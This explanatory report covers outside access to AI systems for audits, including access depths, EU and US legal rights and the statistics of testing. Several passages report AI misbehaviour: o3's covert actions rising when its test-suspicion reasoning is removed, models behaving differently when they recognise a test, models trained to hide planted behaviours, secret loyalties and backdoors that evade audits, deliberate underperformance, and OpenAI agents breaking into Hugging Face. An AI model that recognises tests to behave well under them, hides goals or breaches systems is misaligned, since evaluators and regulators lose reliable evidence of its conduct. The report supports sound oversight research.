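# Third-party access to AI systems for audit and evaluation: what is granted and what is used

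## What does it mean to have access to an AI system, and to use it?

Third-party access to an AI system is the opportunity for someone who neither built the system nor works for its developer to examine it. It ranges from typing questions into a public chatbot to spending weeks in a company's offices with its source code, unreleased models and engineers. This range makes promises of access hard to judge. In September 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out the signed terms in November. Several AI safety researchers judged them much narrower than the promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

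To compare a promise of access with a set of terms, a reader has to know who is asking, what the company grants, and whether anyone used it.

### Who wants access, and why

A developer builds the model and a deployer puts it to use. A hospital that runs a triage tool on a licensed model is a deployer; a company that runs a chatbot on its own model is both. The developer usually holds most of what outsiders want to examine, and it has reasons to give them access. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside tests check the company's safety claims, guard against its blind spots and make risks more visible. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add commercial reasons, since an outside assessment can win over cautious corporate customers and may serve as evidence in court. Several of the paper's nearly fifty authors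 work at organisations that evaluate models for a living, and it argues for much wider access than exists today. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, list trade secrets and privacy among companies' reasons for resisting access, and note that even ordinary query access can let an outsider extract training data or copy a model's abilities into a rival.

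Deployers want assurance that they cannot produce themselves. If a competent outsider has assessed a model, each buyer need not test it from scratch and can later show that it took reasonable care. But deployers also hold evidence that auditors need. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, found that different organisations may hold the relevant parts. An auditor with one company's full cooperation may therefore still lack access to the faulty part.

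A regulator wants to know whether a company obeys the law. According to Brundage and colleagues, governments rarely do the auditing themselves, but set standards and act on violations. So a regulator may care more about reading the auditor's full, unredacted report than about querying the model. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are also government bodies, but they test models and do not enforce the law. Developers have fixed safety problems that the two found before release.

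An appointed auditor checks a system, or a company's practices and claims, against a stated standard, and wants enough evidence to sign a conclusion. Auditors in other fields often get that evidence routinely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* cites IT auditors, who see all the material on a firm's operational processes, and argues that intellectual property has not kept auditors out of other industries.

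An invited evaluator tests, at the developer's request, what a model can do or how it behaves, and wants the freedom to find what the developer missed. But Brundage and colleagues write that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of invited work.

Uninvited researchers (academics, journalists, campaign groups) mostly use the public product to study how a system treats the people who encounter it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outsiders often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests, so no single actor sees everything. Such research carries legal risk. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) records a cease-and-desist order against New York University researchers who studied how Facebook delivers advertisements, and legal threats from Instagram against the German group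 AlgorithmWatch.

An organisation can move between these roles. A university laboratory that collects a chatbot's answers on its own initiative is an uninvited researcher. The same laboratory under contract to the developer is an invited evaluator, who will probably see more and may have to ask the developer before publishing.

### What access can cover

Debate about access tends to consider only the model, but Brundage and colleagues list several dozen kinds of material that a company could open to an auditor, from output probabilities to board minutes and casual conversations with employees. The table groups these into six categories and adds computing resources and time.

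| What access can cover | In plain words | A question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Sending inputs and reading outputs, with the safeguards on or off | Will it give dangerous instructions to a user who insists? |
| Its internals | The weights (numbers learned in training) and activations (values computed while it handles an input) | Does it process a question differently when it detects a test? |
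| Data | Training material, test sets, records of decisions | Did the test questions appear in the training material? |
| Logs | Records of what a running system did, and when | Did an automated agent go outside its permitted area? |
| Documents | Policies, internal test reports, board minutes, earlier audits | Did managers know of a bad result before release? |
| Staff | Interviews, informal talk, a seat in meetings | Do teams follow the written procedure? |
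| Computing resources | Processors and software for running tests | Can the evaluator repeat a test often enough to trust it? |
| Time | The days for which everything else stays open | Can the evaluator follow up an odd result? |

How much an evaluator can learn from the model depends on the depth of access, from outputs alone to the full internals, but the factors in the other rows matter too. Goyal and colleagues measured trade-offs among some of these factors. They simulated auditors with probes, small neural networks that receive whatever an auditor may see of a target model and estimate the property under audit. They varied how deep the probe's access to the target went, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

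In one task, the probe had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, across a population of 1,650 small classifiers. More queries and a larger probe helped more than access to the classifier's internals. In another task, the probe had to catch a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another, and access to internals was decisive. The researchers trained these classifiers themselves, and they are tiny beside a commercial chatbot, so the measured trade-offs between kinds of access should not be assumed to hold for larger systems. An auditor who cannot get access to internals can still ask whether more queries or more computing power would be enough.

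In that study, Goyal and colleagues use "data" to mean the number of queries an auditor may make, whereas in much other work on audits it means datasets and records. A company may withhold datasets and records even while it allows unlimited queries.

The time evaluators are given is part of their access, though it is easy to overlook because contracts treat it as scheduling. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes time in its access levels. The most generous level gives evaluators full internal reports and transcripts, and more than 20 business days because methods that use a model's internals take longer. Goyal and colleagues describe a shorter investigation, which followed a breach in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and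 seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. An incident investigation is a different job from a capability evaluation, so the two periods are not directly comparable, but six days leaves little time for questions that nobody thought of beforehand.

### Five stages between a right and a result

Getting from access to a finding that others can rely on takes several steps. The five stages below are this report's own division, not a standard of the field.

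1. Granted: a rule or contract allows the access.
2. Requested: a third party asks for it.
3. Delivered: the material, the login or the desk arrives.
4. Used: the evaluator does the work.
5. Reported: the findings reach readers outside the company and the evaluator.

On this scheme Altman's promise in September granted nothing, being neither a rule nor a contract. The agreements of November did.

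Access may go unused because no one requests it. Eligible groups may not know about it, or may expect it to take more effort than it is worth. *Access Denied* (2025), on data for algorithm audits, cites the view that getting enough access for a thorough analysis takes "extraordinary efforts". Some may not want it. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a study of auditors' tools, auditors were wary of reforms that would give platforms more control over which data are released, even though those who collected data from outside the platforms had to protect themselves against lawsuits and retaliation.

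A company might refuse a request for access even when the requester has a legal right to it, since a company that expects no penalty loses little by refusing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* gives the example of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, where weak enforcement makes access hard to obtain despite the legal right.

Failures in delivery are less obvious, because the company can truthfully say that it handed something over. *Outsider Oversight* describes social scientists who worked directly with Facebook to obtain data. The company replied late and released incomplete data without a clear data dictionary (the key that explains what each field means), so the researchers could not decipher what they had.

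An evaluator without enough staff cannot use the access it is granted. Teams in this field are small. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the non-profit safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to a three-week pilot inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Those two researchers found several vulnerabilities, but a group that could not spare even one person for three weeks would get nothing from the same access.

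The same pilot shows how reporting can fall short even when everything else has worked. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the agreement gave the public only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information.

### Four per cent or thirty-three

A single figure for "use" can mislead because the process can stop at any point between access being offered and results being published. In a hypothetical example, a law entitles 100 research groups to request data from AI companies. Of these, 30 ask, 12 receive access, 9 finish their work and 4 publish.

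| Stage | Groups | Share of the 100 entitled | Share of the 30 who asked | Share of the 12 served |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granted | 100 | 100% | | |
| Requested | 30 | 30% | 100% | |
| Delivered | 12 | 12% | 40% | 100% |
| Used (work finished) | 9 | 9% | 30% | 75% |
| Reported (published) | 4 | 4% | 13% | 33% |

If "use" means use that ends in a published result, the rate of use is 4% of the groups entitled to access and 33% of the groups served. If it means finished work instead, the rates for the same groups are 9% and 75%. A critic of the law will quote 4% and a company proud of its cooperation 33%, and a reader who sees only one of these figures cannot tell that they describe the same events. Any claim about use therefore needs a stated denominator and a stated definition of use.

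The 4% is the product of the four steps:

30/100 × 12/30 × 9/12 × 4/9 = 4/100

Separating the stages shows where the losses occur. If every finished study were published, the law would yield 9 publications instead of 4. If the companies served all 30 groups that asked, and the groups finished and published at the same rates as before, it would yield 10. If all 100 groups asked and the later rates held, it would yield about 13. That last figure is the least believable, because the 70 groups that didn't ask probably differ from the 30 that did, and many may have no question that the data could answer.

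Granting access by invitation inflates the measured rate of use. If a developer invites four evaluators and all four take part, it can report that 100% of them used their access. But the developer chose evaluators who wanted to take part, and the figure leaves out organisations that wanted an invitation and never received one.

### Unused, or not known to be used

Outsiders can rarely see every row of the table. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers let third parties see non-public information, they typically do so through bespoke contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. In the invented example, an outsider sees 4 publications but can't distinguish the 5 groups with access that finished without publishing from the 3 that never finished.

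If the companies disclose that they served 12 groups, an outsider can work out that between 4 and 12 of them completed their work, a rate between 33% and 100%. The true rate is 75%. If the companies do not disclose the 12, the outsider has no denominator for calculating a rate.

Access can be used before any published report shows it. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, two researchers worked from 21 July to 11 August, but METR and Redwood did not publish their summary until 22 October. Anyone counting published reports in September might have concluded that the access had gone unused. Brundage and colleagues note that even published information rarely lets a reader judge whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

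Recording access as "not used" requires its own evidence, such as a regulator's register that lists no requests, account logs that show no queries, or a statement from the evaluator that it never began. Without such evidence, the correct entry is "not known to be used".

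## What can an evaluator find out at each depth of access?

Evaluators describe the depth of their access with terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, they send inputs to a system and read its outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some of what happens inside, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, they have full access to the model, including its weights and activations, and can retrain it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) added outside-the-box access, which covers the material around the model, namely training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This access can be granted separately from the other kinds. An evaluator can read a developer's internal reports without querying the model, or hold the model's weights and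 know nothing about the data used to train it.

Later arguments for deeper access build on a January 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues. When it appeared, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied on black-box access and a little documentation. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can try every possible input, so a test that finds no fault shows only that the inputs tried caused none. Access to internals gives an evaluator stronger ways to search for faults and, sometimes, grounds for conclusions about inputs that nobody tried. Background material helps the evaluator decide where to look. They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, since readers cannot interpret a result without knowing it, and that audits needing more scrutiny need deeper access. Few people would dispute the need for disclosure. The claim about deeper access is partly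 empirical, and some of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and would benefit from better access.

### Black-box access

The simplest black-box technique is a fixed set of test questions. Evaluators also try by hand to talk a model past its safeguards, run automated searches for inputs that make it misbehave, or develop an attack on an open model and then try it on the closed one. A black-box auditor may have little to work with. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the auditor was an AI model that could run calculations, send inputs to the model under audit and read its predictions, but had no weights, files or network connection.

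Even so, two evaluators with black-box access may be testing different things. The public product usually has filters that screen requests and answers, so when it refuses a dangerous question, the evaluator can't tell whether the model or a filter refused. Testing a version with the filters off settles that. A helpful-only model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, can show whether the model can answer the question. If the developer also shares the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text the model produces before its answer, the evaluator may be able to tell a model that can't solve a task from one that deliberately fails it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* counts all of these as black-box access, because the evaluator still only sends inputs and reads outputs.

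Black-box access suits questions about what a particular system does. For example, to find out whether a hiring tool lowers an applicant's score when only the name on the CV changes, an evaluator can submit the same CV under two names and attribute any difference to the tool. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, see this as the main strength of black-box access, because the evidence comes from the system itself and the same test works on any model, however the developer built it. They recommend black-box access as the minimum for every audit, with more access where the question requires it.

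The same evaluator cannot tell why the scores differ or what the developer intended. Equal scores would not prove that the tool is fair, either. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the system's answers to them.

### What a clean run of queries proves

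Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the queries it receives, and an evaluator sends n independent queries. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none does, the evaluator can ask how large p could be before a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for small p gives:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If an evaluator runs 10,000 queries without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. The true rate may be zero, but the evaluator cannot distinguish zero from any rate up to about three in 10,000. At 0.03%, a hypothetical product that answers 100 million queries a day would fail about 30,000 times a day.

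By the same formula, an evaluator needs about 3 million queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once. With 10,000 queries, the chance is about 1%.

Whether 10,000 clean queries are enough depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting hypothesis is like a legal presumption and the other side has the burden of proof. If the law presumes that a system is safe, 10,000 clean queries leave that presumption in place. If the developer must show that the system fails less than once in 10,000 queries, the developer needs about 30,000 clean queries. Cen and Alur say the auditor should first set the hypothesis and the tolerated error, then work out what evidence the test requires and what access is needed to get it.

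One assumption behind the 3/n bound is that queries are independent, and a real evaluation can easily break it. Ten thousand rewordings of 100 questions might, in the worst case, give the evaluator no more information than 100 queries would, and the bound would then be 3%.

The test inputs must also resemble real use, because the bound holds only for the mix of inputs that the evaluator drew from. An attacker ignores that mix and searches for one input that works. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read) than particles in the known universe. Because an evaluator can't test them all, the worst behaviour found in a search is only a lower limit on the model's worst behaviour.

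Finally, the model must behave the same way in a test as it does in use. Several recent models give reason to doubt that.

### Grey-box access

Token probabilities can replace many repeated queries. Suppose a model, asked whether a forged document is genuine, answers "yes" one time in a thousand. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes", while one who sees token probabilities can read the 0.1% from a single query.

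Token probabilities save the most samples when the failure takes one recognisable form. Harmful instructions can begin in many ways, so no single probability covers them all. Token probabilities also describe only the inputs the evaluator tried, so failures on other inputs can go unnoticed.

Other grey-box techniques include changing how the model picks its next word and reading the scores that safety filters assign to a request. Those scores can show whether a filter caught a harmful request by a wide or narrow margin, which an evaluator can't tell from a refusal alone.

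People disagree about whether fine-tuning counts as grey-box or white-box access. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, and evaluators use it to find out whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* counts it as grey-box when the evaluator supplies the examples and the developer doesn't filter them, and as white-box only when the evaluator can also set the training objective. Two companies could therefore both promise "grey-box access" while only one allows fine-tuning. A contract that lists the permitted techniques avoids this problem.

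### White-box access

An evaluator with white-box access can compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if each part of the input or each weight changed slightly. A program can use gradients to move towards an input that makes the model fail, whereas a black-box search has to rely on trial and error. The evaluator can also alter the activations, or use interpretability tools that try to identify what the model represents internally. All of this can be done remotely under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access, which lets the evaluator run any process on the model but not copy its parameters.

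Casper and colleagues' best example concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box evaluator can present the user as conservative, then as liberal, and compare the answers. If the answers match, that is evidence only about the prompts tested. With access to activations, the evaluator can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model seems not to represent the user's politics, which is evidence about untested prompts too. This is not proof, because the classifier may be poor. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has shown how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

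Weights can't tell an evaluator who approved a release, which data the developer left out, or whether anyone saw a warning and ignored it.

### Does access to internals find more?

Che and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of attacks made with and without access to internals. They used eight published methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. With one model from earlier work, this gave them 65 variants. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the input and six that altered the model's weights or activations.

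The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input-only attack on 64 of the 65 variants. One removal method cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 70% to 26%, close to guessing. The best input-only attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator limited to queries might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the internals raised it to 66%. On 60 of the 65 variants, fine-tuning also matched or beat an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private from most of the team.

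If the developer plans to publish the weights, or if someone might steal them, the fine-tuning result describes the actual risk. For a model that users can reach only through a chat window, it gives a cautious overestimate of what a clever prompt might do. Access to internals modestly improved the prediction of the worst input-only attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. All the models descend from one small model, and Casper is also an author of this paper, so a replication on larger models by another group would be very useful.

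Later evidence gives less support to the view that deeper access is better. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring one country's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent made 16 attempts to investigate each model with each set of tools, and submitted ten guesses at the end of every attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

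| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that gets the model to continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

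The white-box tools all did worse than the best black-box tools. They helped on the models that were easiest to audit, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but did slightly worse than plain chat on the models with the strongest training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute much of this to the agent, which often failed to use a tool well or was misled by its output. For example, steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have.

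The results of such an experiment depend on both the agent's access and its skill in using it, and this agent ran on a small model. The behaviours were also narrow and all planted in the same base model, so the findings may not apply to more diffuse faults that arise from ordinary training. *AuditBench* cites an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

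The most successful black-box tools in the table also need more than an ordinary chat window. They require an interface that lets the evaluator write the start of the model's reply or drop the chat format altogether. For some investigations, such an interface may be more useful than access to the weights.

The two sets of results are compatible. Che and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and fine-tuning is a direct way to recover a suppressed ability. The agent in *AuditBench* had to work out what was wrong without knowing what to look for, and internals gave it noise as well as evidence. In simulations by Goyal and colleagues, the value of internals also depended on the task. An evaluator who wants to know whether a specific ability survives therefore has a strong case for fine-tuning access, while one with a few days and an open-ended brief may do better with a flexible interface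 and more queries.

### Outside-the-box access

Some faults are easier to find in the training material than in the model. According to *AI Deception* (2025), auditors can search a training set by keyword or by meaning, group similar items, and trace a suspicious behaviour to its likely source. Casper and colleagues cite dataset audits that found hateful content and child-abuse material in widely used training sets. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested models with a planted loyalty to one politician. None of five black-box techniques detected the loyalty when the auditor did not know whom it favoured. Checking the training data did pick out planted examples, though less precisely as they became rarer.

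An evaluator who can see the training procedure can learn what objective the developer gave the system. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. An outside auditor with the formula might have asked Facebook to justify that weight years before a whistleblower made the matter public in 2021.

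The training data and procedure do not determine how the finished system behaves. Developers can train many different models on the same data, and those models may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Cen and Alur therefore rank access to the trained model first and treat other access as a supplement. Google went further while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It also covers only performance, and an auditor may also want to know how the company made its decisions.

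Internal test results help an outside evaluator avoid repeating work and see where the developer's own testing was thin, but they come in very different forms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that, for one evaluation, METR received only OpenAI's confirmation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full reports and transcripts would show whether a low score came from the model's limited ability or from half-hearted testing, which METR could not have worked out from the confirmation.

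All this material comes from the company under examination, which can choose what to hand over. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company. They regard the first, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, as the peak of current practice, and do not consider the third and fourth feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

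### Models that recognise a test

Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that black-box results are guaranteed to match how an AI system would behave in practice, whereas human recruiters can act differently when audited. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, published on 20 May 2026, argues that this guarantee no longer holds. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have speculated in their written reasoning that they might be in a test.

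A model's speculation that it is being tested can change what it does. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing the passages in which o3 suspected a test nearly doubled its rate of covert actions (roughly, misbehaviour that the model hides), from 13.2% in the unedited test to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

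An evaluator who reads only a model's reasoning will miss any suspicion of being tested that the model doesn't write down. For its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic reported signs of test awareness at a rate of 0.8% in the written reasoning and 6.5% in the activations. This gap is the main argument for white-box access, because an evaluator without the activations would have missed most of the test awareness Anthropic found.

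The effect on the 3/n bound is easy to work out. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test queries and always behaves well on those, whatever it would otherwise have done. Only the remaining n(1 − r) queries carry information, so the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − r))

If the model recognises 6.5% of queries as tests (r = 6.5%), 10,000 clean queries count as 9,350, and the bound rises only from 0.030% to 0.032%. If r is 90%, they count as 1,000 and the bound is 0.3%. If the model recognises every test, a clean result gives no evidence about its behaviour in use.

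An average rate like 6.5% therefore matters less than which tests models recognize as tests. Staged scenarios that tempt a model to deceive or seize control probably look more like tests than routine questions do, so r could be far higher than average for them. This makes the argument for access to activations stronger for tests of deception than for, say, a check of medical accuracy.

In a post produced with AVERI, the auditing institute where Miles Brundage works, Apollo Research goes further and says that evaluators must assume that test awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. Both organisations have a stake in deeper access. Apollo asks for access to raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer has learned to suppress a model's internal signals of test awareness, outside evaluators should be able to use that method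 too. When Anthropic suppressed these signals in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Steering may itself cause some of the behaviour that appears after suppression. In *AuditBench*, steering towards honesty produced false confessions. Someone who steers a model needs a comparison, such as the same steering applied to a model known to be sound, before treating the extra misbehaviour as real.

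### Levels of access

Depth is only one part of an access agreement. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* separates model access, information about the model, and time, then combines them into Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Black-box queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, visible reasoning, filters on or off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, token probabilities, filter responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own objective, full access to filters |
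| Training data | Excluded topics, hazardous topics included, areas covered by fine-tuning | Nothing | Detailed contents and how the company selected them |
| Deployment | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and permissions | Settings for tools, data connections and sampling | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about what the tests found | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
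| Safeguards | List of measures, design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or when release depends on the result |

The paper matches the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, but this is its own interpretation and others may dispute it. Level 1 requires more than its official description, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests. It includes helpful-only versions of the model, the raw reasoning and the design of the filters, so giving an evaluator a month with the public chatbot falls far short of it.

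The three parts also limit one another. An evaluator with only a week can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal reports. Token probabilities can partly make up for a lack of time because they give precise results from fewer queries. But the paper argues that no part can fully replace another. Some hidden faults, such as a backdoor (a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off), remain very hard to find through queries even when the evaluator has the full training data.

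The January 2026 paper places Level 3 beyond current practice. It says outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, but it relies on public information and could have missed a confidential arrangement. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* has a table of typical access that lists grey-box access for trusted third-party auditors and grey- or white-box access for regulators, but the table covers all kinds of AI systems.

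Apollo Research's post contains no counterexample from the following four months. Anthropic itself ran the experiments cited in the post that read or altered a closed model's activations. Apollo's work with OpenAI on o3 changed the text of the model's reasoning, which requires more than ordinary black-box access but does not require access to the activations. The post lists activations among the things evaluators should receive. Both documents predate the embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic, so whether the January statement still holds depends on what those evaluators are allowed to see.

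## Who has a legal right of access, and what happens if it is refused?

The European Commission can by law demand deeper access to an AI model than Level 3 includes. Under rules it adopted in July 2026, it can ask for a model's weights and for access to the machines that run it. Almost no one else has such a right. Most AI laws that provide for outside examiners instead require the company to hire one, and hold it accountable to the state if it doesn't.

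If a company refuses access, an authority with a legal right to it can penalise the refusal itself. An auditor hired by the company can complain or decline to sign, but usually can't compel the company to grant access.

The table lists the main AI-specific legal instruments as of early December 2026. A general-purpose model is one that can serve many purposes, like the models behind ChatGPT. A high-risk system is one that companies use in a sensitive field such as hiring, or build into a regulated product such as a medical device.

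| Instrument | Who gets access | To what | On what trigger | In force | Sanction for refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | European Commission | Documents and information from providers of general-purpose models | A formal request | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission and experts it appoints | The model, up to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Insufficient information, or an inquiry into systemic risk | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The same fine |
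| EU AI Act, Article 74 | National market surveillance authorities | Documents and data sets of high-risk systems; source code as a last resort | Need, and for source code a reasoned request | High-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Penalties under national law |
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | Notified bodies (approved private certifiers) | Documents, data sets, premises; the trained model as a last resort | The provider applies for a certificate | The same dates | No certificate |
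| EU Code of Practice | External evaluators the company chooses | Model access and information suited to the risk | Assessment of a model with systemic risk | August 2025, for signatories | None under the Code itself |
| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor the developer hires | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Yearly audit | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
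| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Nothing | None | SB 813 from 1 January 2027 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | No auditor | Nothing | None | 1 January 2027 | None for refusing an auditor |
| White House Accord | An external auditor, under a voluntary pledge | No legal minimum | The company's own commitment | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | The Institute | Whatever the developer agrees to | Agreement | No statute | None |

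### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. Its less intrusive power is to request information under Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and must warn of possible fines. The company writes the answers itself, and the AI Office gets no access to the model.

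Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, a consolidated text from July 2026, the AI Office can examine the model itself after consulting the board of EU member states. It can do so if the company's answers under Article 91 are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the Act associates with the most capable models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes an alert from the Act's scientific panel as the trigger for an inquiry into systemic risk. But the legal text allows such an inquiry "in particular" after an alert, so the AI Office could apparently open one without an alert and without first sending written questions.

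Article 92 mentions only source code, APIs (the interfaces through which programs query a model) and "further appropriate technical means". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, gives the details. It allows the European Commission to ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. Altman promised outside evaluators similar access in September, but under the regulation the Commission decides what it needs.

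The Commission can set minimum technical requirements for the evaluators' connection, including how many queries it must handle. An evaluator who needs 3 million queries for a good chance of catching a one-in-a-million failure would wait about 35 days at one query per second, but just over eight hours at 100 per second. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the developer doesn't see the test questions.

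The Commission can give the work to independent experts. It may find them through an open call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use its ordinary procurement procedures. An appointed expert has legally backed access to a general-purpose model, but works on the Commission's behalf and has no separate claim against the company. The expert must keep business secrets confidential, and the implementing regulation gives the expert no right to publish.

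Finding such experts may be difficult. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Organisations that have worked with the developers, such as METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, have much of the practical experience of testing the most capable models. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but a strict reading would leave few eligible experts. A provider may also object to an expert, but only on the ground that the expert fails the legal criteria.

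### What a refusal sets in motion

If the Commission asks a company for the weights of its model, the company can request an extension before the deadline, giving reasons. If the company does not provide the weights by the deadline, the Commission can open proceedings and send its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. After that, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

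The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years, and a court case over the decision pauses it.

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation lets officials enter a data centre and copy the model. A company that valued the secrecy of its weights above 3% of its turnover could keep refusing access, but it would risk its business in the EU, because the AI Office can restrict a model's availability in serious cases. The Commission can also order a company to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A refusal of access might not be enough on its own.

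### What the Commission has used since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, so he may have seen the letters. He reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead, because a company may lawfully ignore the "simple" requests that the Act allows about AI systems, whereas Mondaq describes the August requests as binding.

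One set of requests concerned safety and security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, it was known by October that OpenAI and Anthropic had been asked about attacks their models carried out during tests.

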